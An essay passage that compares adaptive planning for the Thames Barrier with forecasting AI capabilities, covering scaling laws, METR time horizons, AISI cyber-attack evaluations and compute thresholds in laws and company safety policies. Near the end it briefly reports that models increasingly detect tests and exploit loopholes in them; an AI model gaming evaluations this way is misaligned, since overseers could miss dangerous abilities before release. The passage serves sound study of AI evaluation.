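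London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists the plan's four types of option for the end of the century. London could improve the existing barrier, combine it with land for storing flood water, build a new barrier further downstream, or build a barrier with locks. The Environment Agency's seven current options are versions of these. Flood storage would use four areas of marsh. A new barrier could be built at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach, with one or two sets of gates. The agency could also add a second set of gates and locks to the existing barrier. Locks let ships through while the gates are shut, which matters once the barrier has to close for ordinary high tides as well as storms.

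The pathway starts with the river walls and reaches the barrier later:

| Deadline | Measure | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | Raise walls downstream of the barrier by about 30 to 60 cm | They are expected to fall below the required standard against storm tides |
| 2050 | Raise some walls upstream by about 50 cm | Regular high tides will be higher, and the barrier can't close for all of them |
| 2070 | Put the chosen barrier option into operation, and raise downstream walls by another 100 to 150 cm | The existing barrier is expected to stop giving the required protection |
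| 2090 | Raise some upstream walls by another 50 cm | Regular high tides will be higher again |
| 2120 | Have a barrier with a second set of gates and locks | Raising the upstream walls a third time would change the riverside too much |

Hall, Harvey and Manning, in *Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London*, follow the sequence to 2300 and find two further turning points. At one, a movable barrier needs pumps beside it to drain the Thames. At the other, the only workable defence is a permanently closed barrier, with pumps lifting the whole flow of the river over it.

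If projections change, the agency moves the dates but not the heights, which makes the plan much less dependent on the models. An engineer who builds once for 2100 has to know how high the sea will be in that year. Under the pathway, she knows that the next stage is 50 centimetres of wall and needs the projections only to estimate when to build it. If the sea rises more slowly than expected, the city will have paid for the wall sooner than it had to, but the wall will still be useful.

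*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* turns a projection into a decision date by starting from an indicator, such as sea level, and the value at which London needs the next measure. The planner estimates when the indicator will reach that value and subtracts the time needed for planning and construction. Because the estimate is uncertain, she uses the early end of the range. If sea level will probably reach the value in 2070 but might reach it in 2060, and the work takes 30 years, she must decide by 2030 instead of 2040.

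The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade, tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls and the number of people at risk. The Thames Barrier has a limit of 50 closures a year on average. With more closures, crews would have too little time for maintenance, and the barrier might fail to close when needed.

The agency sets its dates using the highest UK scenario, a sea-level rise of 1.15 metres at Southend between 1990 and 2100, and tests the plan against other figures. This is cautious, since the Met Office and Bristol study projects about half as much around Britain. It would be expensive if it determined the height of a single barrier, but here it mostly makes the agency build some things earlier.

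The Environment Agency completed its first full revision of the plan in 2023. It brought forward the choice of barrier and moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050. The original plan had favoured two options, upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. In the revision, the agency found that the costs and benefits of the options had moved much closer together, so it kept every option open and will reassess them all by 2030. A planner who had committed to one of the two favoured options in 2012 would no longer have been able to choose among them.

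### Whether the warning comes in time

An adaptive plan fails if the signal to act arrives after the last date on which acting would help. The costs in the table apply only if the city extends its defence in time. Suppose that a late extension raises the cost under a large rise from 95 to 180, and that the chance of being late is $r$. The average cost under a large rise is then $95+85r$, and the average regret is $15+85r$. Once $r$ exceeds about 18%, the average regret is higher than the medium barrier's largest regret of 30, and starting small is no longer the safer choice. The planner has avoided estimating the probability of a large rise, but she now has to estimate how likely her city is to notice the signal and build in time, and for that she at least has a history of earlier projects to use.

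The Thames indicators are hard to interpret. Southend's tide gauge shows the sea rising by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year after 1990. The Environment Agency considers the current rate comparable to its highest scenario. Yet a steady 3.6 millimetres a year would raise the sea by only about 40 centimetres between 1990 and 2100. To reach 1.15 metres, the rise would have to average nearly 13 millimetres a year from 2018 onwards. The two futures look alike so far because, as with the exponential and logistic curves, most of the difference between them is still to come.

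Barrier closures are even noisier. Only three years up to 2020 had more than ten closures, and one of those, 2013–14, had 50. The agency found no statistically significant increase since the barrier opened, though it expected closures to increase faster as sea level rise accelerated.

In August 2026, the Environment Agency added a summary of the 15-year monitoring review to the plan's main web page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). The same month, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates are closing more often than they had expected. The newspaper reported that closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier could take 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion.

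If these figures are right, a barrier that takes 30 years to build and has to work by 2060 needs a decision by 2030, and one that has to work by 2050 needed a decision in 2020. The official deadline for choosing is still 2040. Closures would also reach their limit 15 years before the higher upstream walls are due. The Environment Agency can slow the growth in closures by no longer closing the barrier to relieve river floods, a use it planned to phase out by 2035.

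A fixed plan made in 2012 would have used the same projections and had no scheduled occasion to notice the problem, so the fact that the warning may have come too late is weak evidence against adaptive planning. The agency had watched the sea carefully but been too optimistic about its own structures and procedures. The 2021 review found the walls deteriorating faster than expected. The 2023 revision brought the choice of barrier forward to leave enough time for planning and approval, and lengthened the planning period for the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. In 2026 the reported problem was wear on the gates.

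Better monitoring can't remove the need for a projection. With 30 years of work ahead and a review every five years, the agency may need up to 35 years' notice. In that time, the sea would rise 13 centimetres at 3.6 millimetres a year, or about 45 centimetres at 13 millimetres a year. The trigger has to be at least that far below the level the defences can withstand, so setting it requires an estimate of how fast the sea could rise. This is easier to estimate than the sea's height in 2100 because the period is shorter, but runaway collapse of ice cliffs would change both estimates. Google's alert thresholds for AI models depend on a similar limit on the speed of change.

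The agency can also reduce the notice it needs by doing some of the slow work before it chooses an option. The Environment Agency wants land for a new barrier ready by 2050, and in December 2025 it published maps of two areas of interest, 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend. Until it decides, it needs rights to the land for every option, in an estuary where demand for land is very high, and some of that land will turn out to be unnecessary. The cost of securing the extra land is part of the 20 in the cost table that the city pays for starting small even if the sea hardly rises.

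## How AI capability is forecast from computing power and past trends

An AI developer that wants to follow an adaptive plan needs an estimate like the Environment Agency's. If it tests its models every few months, it has to judge how much more capable they could become before the next test. The agency can use physics to help estimate how fast the sea can rise, but nobody has a comparable theory of how fast AI ability can grow, so forecasters rely on relationships fitted to past data. They use computing power to predict a model's error in training, the error to predict its test scores, and the scores to judge what harm it could do. Many forecasts leave out computing power and extend the trend in scores over time.

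### From computing power to training error

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its training error, or loss, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a loss of 2 is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

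A scaling law predicts the loss from the size of the training run. The most widely used formula dates from 2022, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives it as

$$L(N,D)=e+\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the AI model, and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training text. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited text. Both shrink as the model and its training text grow. The first term, $e$, is the error that would remain with unlimited size and text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Researchers estimate $e$, $a$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from many smaller training runs.

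Suppose $e=1.7$, $a$ and $b$ are both 400, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$, which are close to published values. The computing power needed is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$:

| Parameters | Tokens of text | Relative computing power | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.57 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.92 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.81 |

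Each hundredfold increase in computing power roughly halves the distance to the floor of 1.7. But a developer who has completed only the smaller runs must assume the same formula holds for the largest one. The floor is especially uncertain because no run has reached it. A curve with a floor of 1.5 can also fit the first two rows exactly, but it gives a loss of 1.72 in the last row instead of 1.81. That difference is almost as large as the gain from the final hundredfold increase. The formula could also fail altogether, for example if developers run out of good text and have to train on something else.

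The formula also covers only the first stage of training. Developers then refine the model on particular tasks and let it use more computing power to reason before it answers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from these later techniques.

In November 2026 OpenAI published its loss figures. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed loss as a common measure for safety standards. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anyone forecasting from loss alone would have expected almost no progress in a period when OpenAI's models improved greatly. The loss has fallen sharply since GPT-5.2. Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because models that divide text into different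 tokens or train on different data get different losses even if they are equally good.

### From training error to test scores

To predict a score on a particular test, a forecaster needs a second curve, which relates the loss to the score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined existing data on such curves and found a close fit to a straight-line scaling law, after a suitable transformation of the scores, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

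On some tests, scores get worse as models grow, or get worse and then recover. On others, they stay near zero and then suddenly jump, which researchers call emergence. All-or-nothing scoring can produce such a jump. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves 0.1% of the problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. The jump would surprise someone who saw only the final scores and had not measured the steady improvement on individual steps. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that carefully chosen measures remove some, but not all, of the irregularity.

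Some of the scores outside that 39% may still follow a different curve, but the forecaster has to choose the curve before anyone has trained the larger model. Averaging over many tests would smooth out some of the surprises, though this is little help to a developer worried about one ability, such as designing a pathogen.

*Small-Scale Experiments* cites a more encouraging 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and others, which found that models with the same loss have much the same abilities if they trained on the same data, even when they differ in size and design. But a developer that changes its data for the next generation of models can't count on this. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* instead replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learns to forecast scores. This avoids choosing the wrong formula, but anyone using the network needs a reason to think that patterns learned from past models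 will hold for larger ones. Climate models that learn from data have the same problem.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known trend in AI ability. It expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. It then has the AI model attempt each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. One can write the curve as

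$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human time $t$. The 50% time horizon is $h$, and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 2 hours and $k$ is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. AI models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long and always failed at another third.

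METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates, so a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The line's slope is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so are all the horizons, and their growth rate stays the same.

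But the error may differ between tasks. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the times for those tasks would be too short relative to the easier ones, and the growth rate would be wrong as well. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The fitted curve also assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption using results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Models that improved at a steady rate could progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks very quickly and seem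 to accelerate.

### How a capability index merges many tests

AI models soon score close to 100% on old tests, and nobody may have tried the older models on the new ones. A capability index puts them all on one scale by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. The usual method comes from educational testing, where it is called item response theory. If model $m$ has ability $\theta_m$ and test $b$ has difficulty $d_b$, the expected score is

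$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+\exp[-s_b(\theta_m-d_b)]}$$

The number $s_b$ sets how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. With $s_b=1$, for example, three models and two tests might give:

| | Old test, difficulty 0 | New test, difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, ability 0 | 50% | 12% |
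| Model B, ability 2 | 88% | 50% |
| Model C, ability 4 | 98% | 88% |

Model B took both the old test and the new one, so it connects models A and C even if A took only the old test and C only the new one. The scores determine only differences in ability, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the scores unchanged. The index's makers choose its zero point and units, so a model with twice the index isn't twice as able.

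The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Forecasters use the rule to estimate horizons for models that METR has not measured.

The structural assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. If developers concentrate on programming and mathematics, and most of the tests in the index cover those subjects, the index can rise quickly while other abilities hardly change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that several measures had clearly accelerated, apparently starting with the 2024 models that reason at length before answering. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The Indian Express'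 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's later study of Anthropic relied on a similar index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

### How the tasks and the curve affect the trend

METR changed its collection of tasks in January 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the version of GPT-4, although the models had not changed. The choice of tasks can thus affect the estimated growth rate, even if uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans barely does.

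Another set of tasks gives a similar growth rate but very different horizons. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the horizon doubles about every five months, and GPT-5 has a horizon of 14.5 hours, more than six times METR's figure. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do a week's work would therefore differ greatly depending on which set of tasks was used.

Forecasters must also choose a curve for the trend. METR uses an exponential, which fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It adds that tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings, as in the earlier example of an exponential and a logistic curve.

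The same difficulty applies to acceleration. If the next doubling of a horizon takes 4 months, the first three doublings take 12 months on a steady trend and just under 11 on a trend where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. That difference is hard to detect in noisy data. But the accelerating trend passes every finite horizon within 40 months, because $4+3.6+3.24+\dots=40$. The infinity shouldn't be taken literally, but the two trends soon give very different forecasts.

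Forecasters who agree that a trend is exponential may still disagree about which years to include when fitting it. *METR Time Horizons* compares three lines through the same data. One keeps METR's original doubling time of 7 months, another uses the doubling time of about 3.5 months seen in recent models, and the third returns to 7 months by the end of 2026. In one year, the time horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 on the first line and almost 11 on the second. After two years, the factors are about 11 and 116.

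### Tests that become too easy

METR needs tasks a model can't do to find the task length at which the model fails half the time, and by early 2026 it had few such tasks left. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged collection as "nearly saturated". The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quoted a METR researcher who called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR now labels estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

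Choices in the analysis matter more when few tasks separate the best models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the latest horizons by up to 20%, but had less effect on older ones. Longer tasks would help separate the models, but they take a long time to write. METR and Epoch created a new set of them, but AI models seemed to have partly saturated it before it was finished, according to a reply quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*.

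In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects that these tests look easy only because METR's standard is 50% success. He argues that an 80% or 95% standard would leave plenty of room for improvement and would be a better measure of reliability. This is a fair criticism of the headline figures. METR replies that its 80% horizons are growing at a very similar rate, and that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks and be even more sensitive to analytic choices.

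METR published a harder set of tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. For such long tasks, METR had to rely mostly on estimates of how long people would need, instead of timing people doing them.

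The new tests also include a few tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them good enough to use. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. There are too few of these tasks to estimate a growth rate.

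### The AI Security Institute's cyber forecasts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, estimates time horizons for cyberattacks. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained computer systems. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how quickly AISI's estimates of the growth rate of these time horizons went out of date.

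In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, measured since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. It then tested two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were well above the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of an even faster trend.

The first revision alone makes a large difference. A doubling time of 8 months multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in one year and by 8 in two, while a doubling time of 4.7 months multiplies it by almost 6 and about 34.

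AISI had checked the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is useful evidence that no single model was responsible for the trend, but it covers only the past and assumes that a single exponential describes the whole period. The analyst in the earlier example, who varied only the growth rate of her exponential, also reported a narrow range that missed the outcome, although AISI's misses were in the opposite direction.

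AISI's tests also became too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. Both did this under a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI imposes to keep results comparable with those of older models. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI had this problem even though it measures 80% horizons, the stricter standard that Marcus recommends.

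AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others, but other data support its general finding. METR's results for software imply a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. A study of cyberattacks by Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In all of these sources, horizons double within months and growth has been faster recently. The doubling times differ too much for anyone to say what a model will be able to do in two years.

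### How dated forecasts have fared

Few forecasts of AI ability are specific enough to check. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made one early in 2026, when she predicted METR's longest 50% horizon at the end of that year. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains that the trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours, which she raised to 24 in case progress had sped up. A month later she already thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. By November METR was reporting horizons of about a working week, or some 40 hours. METR had changed its tests, so the comparison is rough, but her forecast was clearly too low.

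Her case also shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of trend. Starting from five hours, twelve months of growth leads to about 16 hours with a 7-month doubling time, and about 50 hours with a 3.6-month one. METR's November result is much closer to 50 hours. A forecast that growth would slow back to 7-month doublings during 2026 would also have been wrong, at least so far.

Others have underestimated the effect of AI on AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 15% to 30% this year, but METR's study of Anthropic found a speed-up of roughly 100%.

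Some forecasts were too high. According to Naam, the original AI 2027 scenario had AI by now completing software tasks that take people months, several times the length METR reports. Its creators have since revised their forecasts. Naam also criticises estimates that convert scores on a capability index into time horizons, because the resulting horizons greatly exceed what AI achieves in everyday work at AI companies.

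These few cases are not a representative sample, since people write about forecasts that went badly wrong. They also cover only a year or two. The climate projections that Hausfather and colleagues tested could be compared with up to 40 years of observations, and there was a physical reason to expect the same relationships to continue. The AI record is good evidence that improvement will continue over the next few months, but much weaker evidence for any particular rate over several years. Bengio and colleagues are suitably cautious about the period to 2030, considering it plausible that progress slows or stops, continues at its present rate, or accelerates dramatically because AI speeds up research on AI.

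### From test scores to real-world harm

Safety thresholds are meant to prevent harm, so a forecaster still has to connect test scores with what people could do with the model in practice. AI companies have the nearest thing to direct evidence, because they can observe how well models do their employees' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

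These results are much worse than one would expect from the test scores. If METR's reported horizon of a working week is for 50% success, it is 10 to 20 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete almost half the time. Naam finds a larger gap at 80% success. He estimates horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long.

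Part of the gap arises because the skilled people METR uses for comparison don't know the project. An expert who does might finish up to ten times as quickly. METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam's exact ratios are uncertain because he had to adjust OpenAI's figures for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and because the horizons he compares them with are estimates.

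He also argues that real-world ability is growing far more slowly than forecast. OpenAI's figures are less clear. In METR's logistic curve with $k=1$, a rise in success rate from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length means the 50% horizon grew 2.9 times in seven months, or doubled about every four and a half months, which is close to the rate on tests. With a steeper curve, $k=1.5$, the same rise means the horizon doubled only once in seven months. The success rates leave little doubt that AI is improving at real work, but the estimated speed depends on the shape of the curve.

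In the OpenAI figures, performance on tests and on real work rose together, which is evidence against some critics' view that the tests show almost nothing. Witkin takes this view in *Against the METR graph*, partly because the tasks rarely involve other people, limited resources or consequences for mistakes. His objection matters a great deal for cyberattacks, because a failed break-in may alert the defenders, whereas a program that fails a test can usually be run again.

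AISI has built simulated company networks to approximate real attacks more closely. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in six of ten attempts, and completed the attack on a second, which no model had done before, in three of ten. However, these networks were small and undefended, and the attacker started with access to them. AISI says its evidence does not show how these abilities would carry over to defended systems.

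Tests can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. AISI deliberately restricts models with a token limit, and in the simulated networks their performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, 40 times that limit. A newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the one AISI tested first, though the two were nominally the same model. Models are also increasingly able to detect tests and exploit loopholes in them. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers could therefore miss a dangerous ability before release.

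Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would not determine how much harm follows. Someone has to want to cause harm, get access to the model, get past its safeguards and overcome the target's defences. Defenders can also use the model to find and repair weaknesses first. The harm from a given level of ability could therefore rise or fall without any change in the model. Bengio and colleagues found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks, but little systematic data on how common or severe the harms from AI-generated scams and fraud are. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The companies had no measured relationship between a test score and the chance of an attack.

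A relationship between test scores and the risk of catastrophe would be very hard to establish. Forecasters can check a scaling law against the next training run, and a time horizon against the next model, but catastrophes are too rare for a similar check. If a model scores highly and no attack follows, that may be because the model was less dangerous than it seemed, because its safeguards worked, or because nobody tried.

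## How forecasts enter AI safety thresholds in law and company policy

Legislators and AI companies have set capability thresholds without waiting for a measured relationship between test scores and harm. A forecast can influence where a rule's threshold lies, when a developer has to test its models again, and how large a safety margin the developer leaves below the level it thinks dangerous. If the threshold is in the wrong place, the rule covers the wrong models. If the next test comes too late or the margin is too small, a model can pass even a well-placed threshold before anyone notices.

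### Thresholds set in training operations

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing the models and reporting serious incidents. A model belongs in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication).

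One can estimate the number of operations, $C$, from the quantities in the scaling law. Training takes roughly six operations for each combination of a parameter and a token, so

$$C\approx 6ND$$

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about $1.2\times10^{24}$ operations, roughly an eighth of the EU's threshold. Training one with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes $1.2\times10^{26}$, twelve times the threshold.

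The Act's preamble gives two reasons for counting operations. When the law came into force, training computation was one of the relevant approximations for what a model can do. Companies also allocate computing power long before training ends, so they can tell in advance whether a model will pass the figure. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that it will. Test scores can't give this much notice, because there is nothing to test until the model exists. A company can easily forecast how much computation it will use, since it decides the size of the training run. It is less certain what a model trained with that much computation will be able to do, but the law presumes that a model above the figure has the abilities it regulates.

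In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold ten times as high, at $10^{26}$ operations. Developers had to tell the government about training runs above it and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was $10^{23}$, presumably because a much smaller specialised model could help someone design a pathogen. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department defined better conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

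State laws still use the higher figure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also uses $10^{26}$.

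The biggest training runs grow quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an illustration in which computing power triples every year. At that rate, a developer that passed the European figure would pass the American one, which is ten times higher, about two years later.

### What training computation misses

In the same illustration, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A level of ability that took $10^{25}$ operations in 2024 would then take about $1.1\times10^{24}$ in 2026, so a model with that ability would fall well below the EU's threshold. Training a small model on a stronger model's answers can also give it much of the stronger model's ability.

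The European and Californian counts include the fine-tuning a developer does after the main training run, but not the computing power a model uses to reason when answering a question. That reasoning has become an important source of improvement. In AISI's simulated attacks, for example, the models were still doing better at 100 million tokens.

The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below the figure as posing systemic risk, after considering factors such as its benchmark results, training data and number of users. The developer of a model above the figure can argue that the model exceptionally poses no such risk. Both routes require someone to examine the model, so they give up the early notice that made counting operations attractive.

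The Act also lets the Commission change the figure as algorithms and hardware improve, but it is unclear whether the figure should rise or fall. If the law is meant to cover the most advanced models, as the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, the figure should rise as the biggest training runs grow. Otherwise the law will eventually cover many ordinary models. If the concern is a fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, the figure should fall as algorithms improve, because training a model to the same ability takes fewer operations each year. A better scaling law wouldn't settle this, because the two aims require different thresholds. In California, the state's technology department has to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

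### Forecasts in the EU code of practice

Companies with models above the EU's figure can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security explicitly requires signatories to make forecasts.

Each company defines risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models have not yet reached. It then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other developers. The company must state its assumptions and uncertainties. When it assesses risks, it may also need to consider forecasts of general trends, such as growth in computing power, algorithmic efficiency and data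 supply.

Two other parts of the code depend on forecasts less directly. Companies must choose "trigger points" for lighter tests between full assessments. They can define these points by elapsed time, training computation or stage of development, among other things. They must also leave a safety margin for improvements in the model after the assessment, weaknesses in the tests and safeguards that may work less well than expected.

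The code sets no minimum margin and no standard of accuracy for the dates, so a company that expects to reach the next tier "between 2027 and 2035" could comply as fully as one that names a particular quarter. The duty could still become useful, because companies give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can later compare the dates with what happened. The code also mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments as a factor in setting the margin. If a company's last three forecasts all predicted dates that were a year too late, the office would have good reason to ask for a larger margin.

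### What companies use as thresholds

Companies mostly define thresholds by what a model can do. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. To set such a threshold, a company has to judge what currently stops an attacker. The company needs a forecast of AI progress mainly to decide when to test its models.

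Thresholds for AI research are different, because here the danger includes the speed of progress. Anthropic warns that AI systems able to speed up AI research could cause all the other threats on its list to develop very quickly. The three companies compare that speed with different baselines:

| Company and date of policy | Threshold for faster research | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research | The expected rate, and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI |
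| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The use of a model makes AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A generation's improvement takes a fifth of the time, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |

A company that doubled its rate of progress would be at Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase. Whether it had reached Google DeepMind's would depend on how one interprets "substantially". OpenAI's row describes its "Critical" level, which a superhuman AI researcher would also reach. OpenAI also has a lower level, for models that help researchers as much as if each had a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

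### When to test again

The companies' early policies tied testing to "effective compute", training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method achieves with one operation what older methods did with three, each operation counts as three. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, required tests each time effective compute doubled. Anthropic's first policy required them after fourfold growth or three months, and Google DeepMind's first framework aimed to test after sixfold growth or three months of fine-tuning.

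In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a model would need a new test after about 4 months under OpenAI's rule, 8 months under Anthropic's and 10 months under Google DeepMind's, ignoring the calendar limits. If progress were twice as fast, each interval would halve. The main advantage of such a trigger is that tests automatically become more frequent as progress speeds up. Its weakness is that effective compute is itself an estimate, and much recent improvement comes from techniques developers apply after the main training run.

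Anthropic's first policy also had a numerical margin. Its tests were supposed to give a warning while the model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Because the tests came after every fourfold increase, this left a factor of 1.5 for errors.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and extended the time limit from three months to six. It explained that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". One round of tests had also finished three days late, and Anthropic had found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. These are sensible reasons to test less often, but Anthropic now needed its estimates of future growth to hold for twice as long, just after finding that it could not make them with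 confidence. The new policy required only informal estimates of how further development would change the results.

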